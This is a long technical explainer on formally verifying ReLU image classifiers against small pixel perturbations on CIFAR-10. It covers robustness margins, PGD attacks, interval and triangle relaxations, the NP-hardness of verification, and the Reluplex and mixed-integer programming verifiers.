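# Formal verification of ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and the scale limits of complete verifiers

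## What a verifier must prove about a CIFAR-10 network

Formal verification of a neural network means proving, rather than testing on examples, that the network's output has some property for every input in a given set. For image classifiers, the usual property is robustness, which means that a change to an image too small for a person to notice should not alter the predicted class. Ordinary networks often lack this property, and researchers have known since 2013 that slight, carefully chosen changes can produce adversarial examples, which are altered images that the network confidently misclassifies even though it classified the originals correctly.

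A verifier is a program that takes a network, an image and a set of permitted changes, and tries to prove that none of those changes alters the prediction. Some verifiers can settle every such question in principle. On networks trained for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, they begin to run out of time between a few thousand and a hundred thousand units, but a network's size is a poor guide to how long a proof takes.

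### The images and the networks

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton assembled CIFAR-10 from a larger collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. According to Krizhevsky's dataset page, CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck), with 10,000 set aside for testing, 1,000 from each class. The UCI Machine Learning Repository dates it to 2009 and lists its original purpose as evaluating generative models, though most people now know it as a classification benchmark. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers.

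A classifier turns those 3,072 numbers into ten scores, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Between the input and the scores are several layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, and each sum then enters a ReLU, the function max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The number that enters a ReLU is its pre-activation. The neuron that applies the function is also called a ReLU, and counts of ReLUs refer to these neurons. ReLUs make verification difficult, because without them the whole network would reduce to a single layer of weighted sums and be fairly easy to verify. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) points out that one can check a purely linear network by solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem for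 which fast methods exist.

Most of the network's ReLUs are in convolutional layers. A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image and computes one weighted sum at each position. With a stride of 2, it moves two pixels at a time, which halves the width and height of the output. Every position of every filter has its own ReLU.

*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) describes a small CIFAR-10 network that later work on verification used repeatedly. The network has two convolutional layers, both with 4 by 4 filters and stride 2. The first has 16 filters, each applied at 16 by 16 positions, which gives 4,096 ReLUs. The second has 32 filters, each applied at 8 by 8 positions, which adds 2,048. A fully connected layer of 100 neurons, each of which takes all 2,048 outputs of the second layer as input, brings the total to 6,244.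 Ten output neurons without ReLUs then produce the scores.

The large design of Wong and colleagues doubles the number of convolutional layers to four. The first two have 32 filters each and the next two have 64 each, followed by two fully connected layers of 512 neurons each. Convolutional layers that halve the image use 4 by 4 filters, and the other convolutional layers use 3 by 3 filters. The following count assumes that the second and fourth layers do the halving.

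| Layer | Output shape | ReLUs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 32 filters | 32 × 32 × 32 | 32,768 | 896 |
| Convolution, 32 filters, stride 2 | 32 × 16 × 16 | 8,192 | 16,416 |
| Convolution, 64 filters | 64 × 16 × 16 | 16,384 | 18,496 |
| Convolution, 64 filters, stride 2 | 64 × 8 × 8 | 4,096 | 65,600 |
| Fully connected | 512 | 512 | 2,097,664 |
| Fully connected | 512 | 512 | 262,656 |
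| Output scores | 10 | 0 | 5,130 |
| Total | | 62,464 | 2,466,858 |

Both totals match the published ones exactly, so the layout is almost certainly right. A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how many ReLUs a verifier must handle. The convolutional layers hold over 98% of the ReLUs but only about 4% of the parameters, because a filter reuses the same few weights at every position but needs a separate ReLU at each. The first layer alone has more than half of all the ReLUs and fewer than a thousand parameters.

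Counting hidden units by hand can also reveal errors in published figures. For the same large design on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, Wong and colleagues reported 28,064 hidden units. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, reported 48,064, which matches the count from the layer shapes.

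### The perturbation set and the margin

Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. The perturbation set, called an ℓ∞ ball, contains every version of the image in which no value has changed by more than a fixed amount, epsilon. On the original scale, a value of 128 can range from 126 to 130 when epsilon is 2/255, and from 120 to 136 when epsilon is 8/255. All 3,072 values can change at once and independently, but each must stay between 0 and 1 after scaling.

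These changes to any one pixel are small, but they can be combined in a great many ways. Even if values could only move in whole steps of 1/255, an epsilon of 2/255 would allow up to 5^3,072 different images, a number with more than two thousand digits, so nobody can test them one by one. Verifiers generally let the values vary continuously, so a proof covers all the whole-step images and everything in between.

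What has to hold across this set is a statement about score differences. Write x for the original image, y for its correct class, P for the perturbation set, and s(c, x′) for the score of class c on an altered image x′. The margin against a rival class j is the correct class's score minus the rival's, and its smallest value over the set is

m(j) = minimum over x′ in P of [ s(y, x′) − s(j, x′) ].

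The network is robust at x if m(j) is above zero for every rival class j. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so there are nine minimisation problems per image. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), uses this formulation. Other papers combine the nine problems into one by also minimising over the rival class, which doesn't change what counts as a proof.

The last layer only forms weighted sums, so the difference between two scores is also a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. A verifier can therefore treat this margin as one extra output neuron and bound it. Any guaranteed lower bound above zero proves robustness, so the verifier doesn't have to find the exact minimum. One altered image with a margin at or below zero disproves robustness. A negative lower bound, such as −0.3, is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive.

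### Why a failed attack proves nothing

A quick way to look for a misclassified image is to attack the network. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, starts at a random point in the perturbation set and repeatedly moves every pixel value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the network's loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. After each step, it resets any value outside the allowed range to the nearest limit. Attackers often repeat the run from other starting points.

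If PGD finds an adversarial example, the network is not robust on that image. If it finds none, the margin is positive at the points it visited but may still be negative elsewhere in the set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on images altered by PGD and then attacked it with epsilon at 8/255. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty. Stronger attacks on the same network found errors that weaker ones missed, so each of these numbers is only an upper limit on the share of images where the network is robust.

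Some evidence suggests that a strong enough attack can find a loss close to the worst case. When Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist where PGD does not reach them.

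Tjeng and colleagues measured how often PGD misses adversarial examples, using a verifier that gives an exact answer whenever it finishes. On one MNIST network, with epsilon at 0.4 on the 0-to-1 scale, PGD gave an error of 39.22% on the test set, while the exact error was 48.98%. So nearly 1,000 of the 10,000 test images withstood the attack without being robust. That epsilon is very large, and on the study's two CIFAR-10 networks the verifier added less than two percentage points to PGD's error figure. PGD failed most often when the nearest adversarial example lay almost at distance epsilon, presumably because few starting points then lead to it. Tjeng and colleagues note that one could exploit this to train a network that looks robust under PGD but is not.

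### Complete and incomplete verifiers

An incomplete verifier replaces the set of outputs the network can produce with a larger set that is easier to describe, called a relaxation. If every margin is positive throughout the larger set, the proof holds for the network too. If some point in the larger set has a negative margin, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce that point. On small MNIST networks not trained for robustness, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best incomplete method they compared could guarantee, on average, less than half the distance to the nearest adversarial example. At that ratio, a network robust up to an epsilon of 0.1 would be certified only up to about 0.05.

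A complete verifier analyzes the exact network. By Li and colleagues' definition, when it rejects an image instead of certifying it, an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist. Verification can take a long time because the verifier may have to treat each ReLU's two states, passing its input and outputting zero, as separate cases, and the number of combinations can double with every ReLU. Researchers therefore set time limits. Tjeng and colleagues allowed 1,200 seconds per image to solve the main problem, and Xiao and colleagues allowed 120.

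With a time limit, a verifier can prove the property, refute it, or run out of time, an inconclusive result that completeness was supposed to rule out. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) define their verifier to return 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive run. They call it unrealistic to assume completeness for modern networks, such as one in their study with roughly 230,000 ReLUs.

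A complete verifier can run out of time on networks with far fewer than 230,000 ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues ran theirs on an MNIST network with a single hidden layer of 500 ReLUs. It proved robustness for 69.19% of the test images, showed that the network failed on 14.36%, and timed out on the remaining 16.45%. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had developed an incomplete verifier together with that network, and it certified 372 of the images on which the complete one timed out. A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has unlimited time, so an incomplete one can prove robustness for some images that a complete one cannot settle within twenty minutes.

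Studies usually report verified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust within the time limit. This is a lower bound on the true share of images that are correctly classified and robust, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. For the 500-ReLU network, the proofs and counterexamples place the true share between 69.19% and 85.64%. Xiao and colleagues stress that a highly robust network can still have a low verified accuracy because the verifier is too slow on it.

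### Stable and unstable ReLUs

A verifier need not consider both cases for every ReLU. Suppose it can show that a ReLU's pre-activation stays between a lower bound l and an upper bound u across the whole perturbation set. If l is zero or more, the ReLU always passes its input through unchanged. If u is zero or less, it always outputs zero. Either way, the ReLU is called stable, and it needs no case split because it acts as a linear function. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is unstable.

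Whether a ReLU is stable depends on the image and epsilon as well as the network. A ReLU that is stable around one photograph of a frog may be unstable around another.

The cheapest way to get l and u is interval arithmetic. Take a neuron in the first layer with only three inputs, whose values in the original image are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.40. Let its weights be 1, −2 and 0.5, and let it add a constant of −0.25. Its pre-activation on the original image is

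0.50 − 0.40 + 0.20 − 0.25 = 0.05.

Suppose each input can change by up to epsilon = 2/255, about 0.0078. The pre-activation is smallest when the inputs with positive weights decrease and the input with the negative weight increases, which gives 0.4922 − 2 × 0.2078 + 0.5 × 0.3922 − 0.25, or about 0.023. The opposite changes give the largest value, about 0.077. The whole range is above zero, so the ReLU is stable. A quicker way to check this is to note that the pre-activation can change by at most epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights, here 3.5 × 0.0078 or about 0.027, which is less than its starting value of 0.05.

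At 8/255 the same sum gives a movement of about 0.110. The range becomes −0.060 to 0.160, so the ReLU is unstable. The verifier now has one more case to split, even though the network has not changed. A real first-layer neuron in the small CIFAR-10 network has 48 inputs (4 by 4 pixels in three colours), but the calculation is the same.

These bounds are exact in the first layer, because the pixel values can vary independently, but not in deeper layers. Suppose two first-layer neurons are copies of the one above, and a second-layer neuron subtracts one from the other and adds 0.02. The copies are always equal, so the pre-activation is 0.02 for every permitted image and the ReLU is stable. Interval arithmetic keeps only the range of each copy and loses the fact that they are equal. At 2/255 it allows one copy to be 0.023 while the other is 0.077, so it computes a range of about −0.035 to 0.075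 and treats the ReLU as unstable.

Interval arithmetic loses more precision with each layer. Xiao and colleagues compared its bounds on MNIST networks with those that exact verifiers compute more slowly. In the third layer, plain interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable ReLUs by as much as 128.5%, and a refined version by less than 36.8%.

Good bounds can show that most of a network's ReLUs are stable and need no case split. On the 6,244-ReLU CIFAR-10 network, which was trained to be easy to certify, Tjeng and colleagues found an average of 371 unstable ReLUs per image at epsilon 2/255. The 500-ReLU network on which their verifier failed for one MNIST image in six had 298. The CIFAR-10 network is therefore about twelve times as large but has only about a quarter more ReLUs that may need a case split.

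Some ReLUs are counted as unstable only because the bounds are loose, and tighter bounds would remove them from the count. Others remain unstable however tight the bounds are, because one image in the perturbation set makes the pre-activation positive and another makes it negative.

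## Why the cost can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs

An unstable ReLU has two possible phases, active (it outputs its pre-activation) and inactive (it outputs zero). Once a verifier fixes the phase of every unstable ReLU, only weighted sums remain, so the margin is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Each pre-activation must also have the sign its phase requires, which restricts the set of images by linear constraints. Finding the smallest margin for one choice of phases is therefore a linear program, solvable in time polynomial in its size.

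Each unstable ReLU doubles the number of cases, so k of them allow up to 2^k. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which presented an early complete verifier for ReLU networks, notes that a solver that treats every ReLU as a plain either-or choice can end up with 2^n subproblems for n ReLUs, and that this happens in practice as well as in theory. An average image on the 6,244-ReLU CIFAR-10 network has 371 unstable ReLUs, which allow up to 2^371 cases, a number with 112 digits.

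One can check a very small network by hand. Suppose the input is a single number x between −1 and 1, and the margin is

m(x) = 0.6 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5).

The first ReLU, A, has pre-activation x, which runs from −1 to 1. The second, B, has pre-activation x − 0.5, which runs from −1.5 to 0.5. Both ReLUs are unstable, so there are four combinations of phases.

| A | B | Values of x | Smallest margin |
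|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | −1 to 0 | 0.6 |
| active | inactive | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 |
| active | active | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 |
| inactive | active | none | – |

The smallest margin is 0.1, so the property holds. No input produces one of the combinations, because x cannot be both below 0 and above 0.5. Listing every case is easy in this example but infeasible with 371 unstable ReLUs, so a practical verifier needs bounds that cover many cases at once.

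### The triangle relaxation

Interval arithmetic gives such a bound, but a loose one. It uses only the separate output ranges of A (0 to 1) and B (0 to 0.5), so its lower bound on the margin is 0.6 − 1 + 0 = −0.4. No input produces that value, because A outputs 1 only when x is 1, and B then outputs 0.5.

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, keeps some of the connection between a ReLU's input and its output. Let z be the pre-activation of an unstable ReLU, with bounds l < 0 < u, and let a be its output. Three linear inequalities replace the exact function:

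a ≥ 0,

a ≥ z,

a ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

On a graph of a against z, the permitted points fill a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true function runs along the two lower sides. The upper side lies above the function except at its two ends. The vertical gap is largest at z = 0, where the function is 0 and the upper side is at −lu/(u − l). For A, with bounds −1 and 1, the largest gap is 0.5. For B, with bounds −1.5 and 0.5, it is 0.375.

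The margin subtracts A's output, so its lower bound depends on how large A can be, and the upper side of A's triangle allows (x + 1)/2. B's output counts in favour of the margin, so only the lower sides of its triangle matter, and these are exact. The lower bound is therefore the minimum over x of

0.6 − (x + 1)/2 + max(0, x − 0.5),

which is −0.15, at x = 0.5. At that point the true output of A is 0.5 but the triangle allows 0.75. The excess of 0.25 is exactly the difference between the true margin of 0.1 and the computed −0.15. The bound is much better than −0.4 but still inconclusive. Tighter values of l and u would not help, because those used here are already exact. The looseness comes from relaxing each ReLU separately.

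In a deeper network, these errors carry over into later layers. Suppose that 0.6 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) is the pre-activation of another ReLU, C, instead of the final margin. Its true range is 0.1 to 0.6, so C is stable. The triangles for A and B allow −0.15 to 0.85, so the verifier has to treat C as unstable and give it a triangle too, with a largest gap of about 0.13. Any neuron that uses C's output then receives the errors from A and B plus a new one from C. Interval arithmetic would give C's pre-activation a range of −0.4 to 1.1, and the largest gap would be about 0.29.

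Ehlers uses the relaxation itself to tighten the bounds. For every neuron, his method solves one linear program to find the smallest value that the triangles allow and another to find the largest. The new bounds give smaller triangles, so repeating the procedure may tighten the bounds further. Each round requires two linear programs per neuron, which is a lot of computation for a network with thousands of neurons.

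### What a split achieves

Since the triangles leave the example undecided, the verifier splits A. In the inactive branch, x is at most 0 and A outputs 0. The pre-activation of B lies between −1.5 and −0.5, so B is stable and also outputs 0. The margin is 0.6 throughout this branch. In the active branch, x is at least 0 and A outputs exactly x. B is still unstable, but its triangle now gives a lower bound of 0.1, the minimum of 0.6 − x + max(0, x − 0.5). Both branches have positive bounds, so the verifier has proved the property with two subproblems instead of four.

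The tree stayed small because fixing one ReLU made another stable in the inactive branch, and because the relaxation in the active branch was tight enough to finish the proof while a ReLU was still undecided. Such savings grow with the number of unstable ReLUs, k. If a verifier proves a branch after j splits, it doesn't need to examine any of the up to 2^(k−j) combinations below it. With 371 unstable ReLUs, proving a branch after ten splits can eliminate up to 2^361 combinations. Finding out how often this happens on a real network requires measuring tree sizes.

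The saving also depends on how much the verifier recomputes after a split. Suppose it splits B first. In the branch with x at least 0.5, A is active and the margin is exactly 0.1. In the other branch x is at most 0.5, so A's upper bound falls from 1 to 0.5, its triangle shrinks, and the lower bound on the margin is again 0.1. If the verifier keeps the old triangle for A, that lower bound is −0.15 and it must split once more.

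Early complete verifiers already had several ways to reduce the number of cases they checked. When Ehlers's solver finds a contradictory set of phases, such as A inactive and B active, it looks for a small subset that causes the contradiction and never again tries a combination containing that subset. Reluplex searches for a counterexample while allowing some ReLUs to have outputs that do not match their inputs. It repairs these mismatches one at a time and splits a ReLU into cases only after repairing it repeatedly. Katz and colleagues found that the search could ignore or discard many ReLUs, which reduced the search space by an order of magnitude or more.

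### NP-completeness

Almost certainly, no method can avoid exponential growth on every network. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether some permitted input makes the network's output violate the property is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Proving robustness means showing that no permitted input causes a violation, so that problem is coNP-complete.

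The argument starts from 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each with three parts joined by "or", and each part is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Katz and colleagues convert any such formula into a network in polynomial time. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the negation of x becomes 1 − x. For a clause whose parts have the values p, q and r, the network computes

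1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r).

If all three parts are 0, the result is 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU's input is zero or negative and the result is 1. The network adds up these results, and the sum equals the number of clauses only if every clause is satisfied. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach the number of clauses would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

One difficulty is that network inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added a small group of ReLUs meant to force each input close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange (2022) showed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that an input of 0.5 also passes this check. They replaced the check with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

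Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which has to show that a solver can check a "yes" quickly. Katz and colleagues proposed an input as the evidence, but did not show that a suitable input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. They use the phases instead. Once the phase of every ReLU is given, linear programming can be used to determine whether a matching counterexample exists. Verification therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded, however many purely linear neurons there are, so the difficulty lies in choosing the phases. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, notes that this argument is a special case of a 1985 theorem by Eduardo Sontag. Wurm also shows that deciding whether a network contains a backdoor, a fixed pattern that changes the network's answer on many inputs, is one level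 above robustness in the standard hierarchy of difficulty if the pattern uses a finite set of values.

The hardness result holds even for very simple networks. Sälzer and Lange need only one hidden layer and one output, with two ReLUs per variable and one per clause. The problem also remains hard for small perturbation sets. According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), verifying a single output of a network with one hidden layer is coNP-hard for any input region that has some extent in every direction. The set of images within epsilon of a photograph is such a region, however small epsilon is.

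These worst-case results mean that no polynomial-time method can handle every network unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The networks in the proofs were constructed to encode logical formulas, not trained to recognise anything. Katz and colleagues expected much better performance in practice, as is often the case with 3-SAT solvers.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that the difficulty of the hard networks does not depend on exact weights such as 1 and ½. Verification remains hard when independent random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 is added to every weight and constant. The proof starts from a version of 3-SAT in which either some assignment satisfies all the clauses or every assignment fails at least a tenth of them. Telling these two cases apart is also NP-hard. In the corresponding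 networks, the highest output is at least m/60 above a threshold in one case and at least m/60 below it in the other, where m is the number of clauses. The total effect of the noise also grows with m, but it is almost always smaller than this distance. The chance that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8), or about 0.03% for 64 clauses.

So if a complete verifier were fast on average over the noise for every starting network, it would give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists also consider impossible. Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. The result rules out one explanation of why they might be easy, which is that their weights are free of exact coincidences.

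### Approximate answers can be hard too

A user might settle for an estimate of the robust radius, the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. An incomplete verifier gives a radius r that is certain to be safe, and the ratio r₀/r, where r₀ is the true radius, measures how conservative the estimate is. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a ratio of 0.99 ln n on every network with n neurons, unless P equals NP. Their proof converts Set Cover, the hard problem of finding the smallest number of sets from a given collection that together contain every element, into a verification problem.

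The theorem concerns large n, but 6,244 neurons illustrate the scale. The natural logarithm of 6,244 is about 8.7, so even guaranteeing that the true radius is less than nine times the certified one would be hard. The theorem applies when distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, not when each value may change by up to epsilon.

The same paper reports far more favourable results in its experiments on small networks, where its fast incomplete methods certified radii within a factor of two to three of the exact ones from Reluplex and ran more than 10,000 times faster. These results are consistent with the theorem, because a method can do well on the networks tested without guaranteeing the same ratio on all networks.

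Estimating a network's maximum output is no easier than estimating a radius. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating this maximum within any fixed factor is NP-hard. Such an approximation would reveal whether the maximum is above zero, which is already hard to determine.

### Width, depth and epsilon

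Froese and colleagues also examine how the running time depends on the number of inputs, d. Each first-layer ReLU switches phase along a flat boundary in the input space, and these boundaries divide the space into regions. Inside each region the first layer is linear, so the second-layer ReLUs also have flat boundaries there and divide the region further. A verifier can list all the regions layer by layer and solve a linear program in each. For a network with ℓ layers, including the output layer, and at most n neurons per hidden layer, this takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, times a polynomial factor.

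Width is the base of this expression, and depth and the number of inputs appear in the exponent. Froese and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (that 3-SAT with n variables cannot be solved in less than exponential time). In particular, one cannot expect a method whose running time grows steeply with d but is otherwise a fixed polynomial in the size of the network. Depth alone can also make the problem hard, since deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even for a network with a single input if the number of layers is unlimited.

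With few inputs, counting regions gives a far lower limit than counting phase combinations. A single layer of 300 ReLUs with five inputs has at most about 20 billion regions, but 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, phase combinations. With 3,072 inputs, counting regions no longer helps. The boundaries of a layer of k ReLUs can produce all 2^k regions as long as k is no larger than the number of network inputs. For the small CIFAR-10 network, which has three hidden layers of at most 4,096 neurons, the expression n^((ℓ−1)d) comes to 2^110,592, which is much larger than the 2^6,244 phase combinations.

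Width and depth also loosen the bounds. A neuron that adds up the outputs of many unstable ReLUs can pick up an error from each, up to the size of the weight times the gap. A wider layer has more such terms, although training may offset this with smaller weights. In a deeper network, the process that made C unstable repeats over more layers, with errors from one layer enlarging the triangles of the next. Width and depth therefore increase the number of splits needed as well as the number of ReLUs available to split.

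For epsilon, one can calculate the effect in the first layer exactly. Let c be a neuron's pre-activation on the original image and S the sum of the absolute values of its weights. If no pixel value reaches 0 or 1, the bounds are c − εS and c + εS. The ReLU becomes unstable once εS exceeds the absolute value of c, and from then on its largest gap is

(ε²S² − c²) / (2εS).

For the earlier three-input neuron, with c = 0.05 and S = 3.5, the gap is about 0.044 at epsilon 8/255 and about 0.104 at 16/255, so doubling epsilon more than doubles the gap. A larger epsilon also makes more ReLUs unstable. It can only lower the true smallest margin, which leaves less room for error in the bound.

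### Splitting the input instead

A verifier can also divide the perturbation set by halving the range of an input value and bounding each half separately. In the worked example, cutting the range of x at 0 is the same as splitting A, because A's pre-activation is x. Repeated cuts can finish the proof even with interval arithmetic. The pieces from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 0.5 have lower bounds of 0.6 and 0.1. Between 0.5 and 1, each piece has a lower bound of 0.1 minus its width, so halving must continue until each piece is 1/16 wide, which adds eight pieces for a total of ten.

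If each of five inputs had to be split into ten pieces, a full grid would have 100,000 boxes, which is still manageable. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks with five inputs and 300 ReLUs each, which were prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so a grid of the same fineness would have 10^3,072 boxes. Even cutting each input's range in two would give 2^3,072 boxes.

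A verifier does not have to split every input range, but splitting just one has little effect when the input is an image. With the filter size and stride of the small CIFAR-10 network, one colour value reaches at most four positions of each first-layer filter, so it affects at most 64 of the 4,096 ReLUs in that layer. Each of those ReLUs takes 48 inputs. If the weights are of similar size, halving one input's range narrows the pre-activation's range by only about 1%, so few unstable ReLUs would become stable.

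Splitting a ReLU removes its whole triangle and restricts many pixel values in combination. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) splits ReLUs for this type of problem and rejects input splitting because it "suffers from the curse of dimensionality". The paper does not measure this, but the arithmetic for CIFAR-10 supports it. Fixing the phases of 371 unstable ReLUs leaves a linear program, whereas halving all 3,072 input ranges may leave many of those ReLUs unstable.

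## Mixed-integer programming on networks of 6,244 and 107,496 ReLUs

Until 2017, complete verifiers could handle only tiny networks, typically with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, according to Katz and colleagues. Their solver, Reluplex, handled networks of 300 ReLUs by delaying case splits as long as possible. Within about two years, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming had produced results for a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs. Better encoding explains part of the increase, and how the larger network was trained explains much of the rest.

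### Repairing ReLUs before splitting them

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear programs. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable and a set of linear equations that connect the variables. When a value lies outside its permitted range, the method moves it back inside and adjusts other variables so that the equations still hold. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for the pre-activation and one for the output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU relation.

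Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They ask whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All trial values start at 0, so the solver raises the output to 0.5. To keep the equations true, it also raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5. That output is inconsistent with the ReLU's pre-activation, which is still 0, so the solver raises the pre-activation to 0.5 as well. This makes x equal to 0.5 and the other ReLU's pre-activation −0.5, which agrees with its output of 0. All the constraints now hold, and the solver has found an answer without splitting any cases.

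The solver splits a ReLU after having to repair it five times. Each split tightens the bounds on other variables, and splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to make all the rest stable. When a branch leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies which earlier split caused it and can undo several splits at once. The solver uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, at some risk of rounding errors.

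The team compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex answered all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, answered three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, it needed case splits only on the five that timed out.

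All eight questions had a satisfying input, and finding one is usually easier than proving that none exists. On one of the harder properties, Reluplex succeeded for 41 networks, taking an average of about 2.7 hours per network and 1.5 million splits in total, and timed out on four more.

Ehlers's solver, Planet, uses a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver to choose each ReLU's phase and a linear program to check whether any input could produce those phases. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) points out that Planet's relaxation is tighter than Reluplex's, but that Planet has no rule for deciding which ReLU to split first.

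### Hours for a few dozen ReLUs

The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, while MNIST networks have 784. Weng and colleagues used Reluplex to find the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example on MNIST networks with 20 neurons per hidden layer. On a two-layer network, it took 38 to 360 seconds per image on average, depending on how they chose the rival class. On a three-layer network, it took 4.7 to 12.6 hours, so adding one layer of 20 neurons multiplied the time by 126 to about 1,100. They judged Reluplex feasible on MNIST only for networks with fewer than 100 neurons.

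*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar search on a network with three layers of 24 neurons. The search covered ten images and all nine wrong classes for each, and Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases. When the same design was trained on images altered by an attack, Reluplex finished 81. Both networks had the same number of ReLUs, so something about the trained weights had made the problem easier.

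Carlini and colleagues could not identify the cause. They suspected that the second network might make less use of its ReLUs' nonlinearity, so they counted how many ReLUs changed phase between each original image and the adversarial example found for it. The counts did not differ significantly between the two networks. But each count compares only two points in the perturbation set, so the networks may still have differed in how many ReLUs were unstable over the whole set.

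### One binary variable per unstable ReLU

A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues use one such variable, b, for each unstable ReLU. It is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive. With z for the pre-activation, a for the output, and bounds l < 0 < u as before, the encoding consists of four inequalities:

a ≥ 0,

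a ≥ z,

a ≤ u·b,

a ≤ z − l(1 − b).

If b is 0, the first and third inequalities force a to be 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0. The fourth reduces to z being at least l, which is already known. If b is 1, the second and fourth inequalities force a to equal z, and the first then requires z to be at least 0. The third reduces to a being at most u. So the four inequalities describe the ReLU exactly. A stable ReLU needs no binary variable, because a single linear equation describes it.

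The solver starts by letting every b take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. For each ReLU, this relaxation is Ehlers's triangle. In the earlier example, ReLU A had bounds of −1 and 1, and at z = 0.5 the triangle allowed an output of 0.75, although the true output is 0.5. The new encoding allows the same point when b = 0.75. Once the solver requires b to be 0 or 1, b = 0 is impossible at z = 0.5, and b = 1 gives the correct output of 0.5.

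When the relaxed solution gives any variable b a fractional value, the solver picks one of these variables and creates two subproblems, one with b = 0 and the other with b = 1. It solves a linear program for each and continues until it has ruled out every branch or found a counterexample. Each subproblem is a node in a search tree, and the number of nodes measures how much case splitting an image required.

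Three of the four earlier verifiers that Tjeng and colleagues discuss used a cruder version of the mixed-integer encoding. It replaces l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. The encoding is still exact for whole-number values of b, but the relaxation is looser. For ReLU B, with bounds of −1.5 and 0.5, M is 1.5 and the largest gap, at z = 0, doubles from 0.375 to 0.75. The gap grows much more for a ReLU that is only just unstable. With bounds of −10 and 0.1, it increases from about 0.1 to 5.

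### Computing bounds and ruling out classes

The encoding needs the bounds l and u. Ehlers's two linear programs per neuron give tighter bounds than interval arithmetic but take longer. Tjeng and colleagues use the linear programs only where they could make a difference, an approach they call progressive bounds tightening.

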